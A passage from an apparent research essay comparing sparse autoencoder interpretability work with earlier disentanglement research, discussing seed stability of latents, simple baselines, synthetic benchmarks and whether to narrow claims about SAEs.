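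Song and colleagues reported a more hopeful average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. The two results use different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. If half the latents had a perfect match and the rest had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used narrower SAEs and, for each design, chose the settings with the highest agreement.

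Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different language models and measures, and neither settles which design is more stable in general.

Researchers who rely on published SAEs could easily overlook this problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Tests that use only Gemma Scope therefore can't show how much a result depends on the seed. Earlier success in matching latents between its layers may also be partly due to the shared seed.

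Disagreement between runs doesn't necessarily mean that the latents are wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, an SAE with 160 latents recovered 80 true features with an average similarity of 0.95. Two such SAEs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because several latents could represent the same feature and which ones did varied between runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reason not to worry too much about random seeds. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, but most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and mostly responded to spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing a set of unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions,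 while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage.

The unstable latents also covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed. This resembles the rotation problem for VAEs, since the data seem to determine the region but not the directions within it. Changing the seed therefore matters little to a researcher who cares only about the region.

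A claim about one latent is hard to reproduce if that latent doesn't reappear when the SAE is retrained. Song and colleagues found that the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, against 0.96 for the most common, so a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour could easily be missing from the next run. Researchers should therefore report how often each important latent reappears, as well as an average for the whole SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also used reproducibility to build an SAE. They pooled latents from several runs, kept the most reproducible and trained the result briefly, and it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. As with VAEs, however, agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct.

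### Comparing with simple methods early

Disentanglement researchers had an early warning that they needed simple baselines, because principal components analysis outscored InfoGAN in the β-VAE paper. But most of the careful tests on downstream tasks came after 2018, when the main methods already existed. SAE researchers moved faster, and within two years of the first SAEs on language models, two studies had compared SAEs with simple probes and steering methods, and DeepMind's team had changed its priorities.

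Mueller and colleagues suggest how to make such comparisons routine. They compare their SAEs with individual neurons, an SAE with random weights, and probes trained on labels. The neurons and the random SAE show how much of a score can be achieved without training an SAE, and the probes show how much better a method can do when it is given concept labels.

An approach can also lose an early comparison and do better in a later version. Slot Attention lost to ordinary clustering, but DINOSAUR, a later method that also uses slots, beat clustering. Early comparisons should limit what researchers claim for an approach, but they don't show that it can't improve.

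The comparison also has to fit the purpose. If SAEs are mainly for finding concepts that nobody has named, as Peng and colleagues argue, a fair test would compare them with clustering or an ordinary word-based classifier, using the same data and the same amount of checking time for each method. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this when they found the same dataset flaw with both an SAE and an ordinary classifier.

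### Benchmarks with known answers

Disentanglement researchers risked judging progress by datasets like dSprites, whose independent factors suited their methods. SAE researchers started with the opposite problem, since they had no list of true features to check against.

Song and colleagues therefore want more benchmarks with known answers, and their own simulations support this. When they made some groups of features more common than others, SAEs with too few latents disproportionately favored the common groups, giving a group twice as common as another about 2.6 times as many latents. Korznikov and colleagues also needed artificial data to show that an SAE can reconstruct fairly well and still miss most of the true features.

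But both teams made their data by adding up a few directions from a fixed list, which is the structure an SAE assumes. A design that does well on such data may do badly on a model that stores concepts as circles or distances, just as a method that did well on dSprites could fail when factors were correlated. Menon and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues partly avoided this problem by controlling the rules behind the text but letting a language model learn its own representation of them.

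The lesson for SAEs is to use artificial data with known answers mainly to find failures. If researchers start to rank new SAEs by their scores on one artificial dataset, they will probably repeat the mistake made in disentanglement research. They can reduce the risk by regularly changing the assumptions behind the data and by checking any top-scoring SAE on a real model.

### Leaving or claiming less

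Researchers who left disentanglement still looked for separate, meaningful variables and still tested most methods on artificial data. Those who moved to causal representation learning also kept studying when data determine the hidden variables. They gave up on finding those variables from separate, unlabelled observations without further restrictions, and they usually stopped assuming that factors vary independently.

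It is hard to say whether researchers did better by leaving disentanglement early, because nobody has compared those who left with similar researchers who stayed. The β-VAE group was working on scenes with several objects by January 2019, and by 2020 Locatello had helped develop both training on pairs and Slot Attention. Those results favor moving early. But Locatello also spent much of 2019 testing how far labels could make disentanglement work, and in 2021 Zietlow and colleagues published an explanation of why VAEs had seemed to work.

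Researchers who moved to new fields still ran into the old problems. Causal methods failed in the light tunnel, and general segmentation models outperformed slot-based models on crowded scenes. The timing of a move probably matters less than whether researchers know why the old approach failed. Those who replaced unlabelled single images with pairs changed the assumption that the theorem had shown to be inadequate, which another penalty on the same data would not have done.

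Interpretability researchers have since taken up some of the theory. David Klindt, who co-wrote a 2020 paper on disentangling natural videos, now applies identifiability theory to sparse codes. Patrik Reizinger worked on that project and on Mueller and colleagues' study. Yujia Zheng and Kun Zhang, who had studied how sparsity makes nonlinear ICA identifiable, are among Song's co-authors. In 2023, Sébastien Lachapelle, Bengio and others connected sparsity with disentanglement, and Menon and colleagues draw on that work in discussing the limits of their experiment.

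SAE researchers can also keep using SAEs but claim less for them. Paulo and Belrose propose treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Peng and colleagues limit their claim to the use of SAEs for finding unknown concepts. DeepMind's team also kept SAEs as a tool, whereas Lee Sharkey's group gave them up.

Narrowing a claim preserves uses that have evidence behind them, such as finding formatting flaws in a dataset, but "useful" may then become too vague to test. Applied disentanglement research avoided this problem when it limited itself to tasks such as separating a speaker's voice from the words, because anyone can listen to the result. An SAE needs an equally definite task. For example, it could be used to suggest causes of a model's behaviour, and researchers could test whether later experiments confirm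 those suggestions more often than suggestions from a simpler method.

Abandoning SAEs makes more sense for someone who wants a full account of how a model works and doubts that the model stores concepts as directions, since a wider or more stable SAE would not remove that doubt. The same doubt is a weaker reason to stop using SAEs to search for unexpected patterns, because a rough list of candidates can be useful even if the SAE's directions are not the units the model itself uses.
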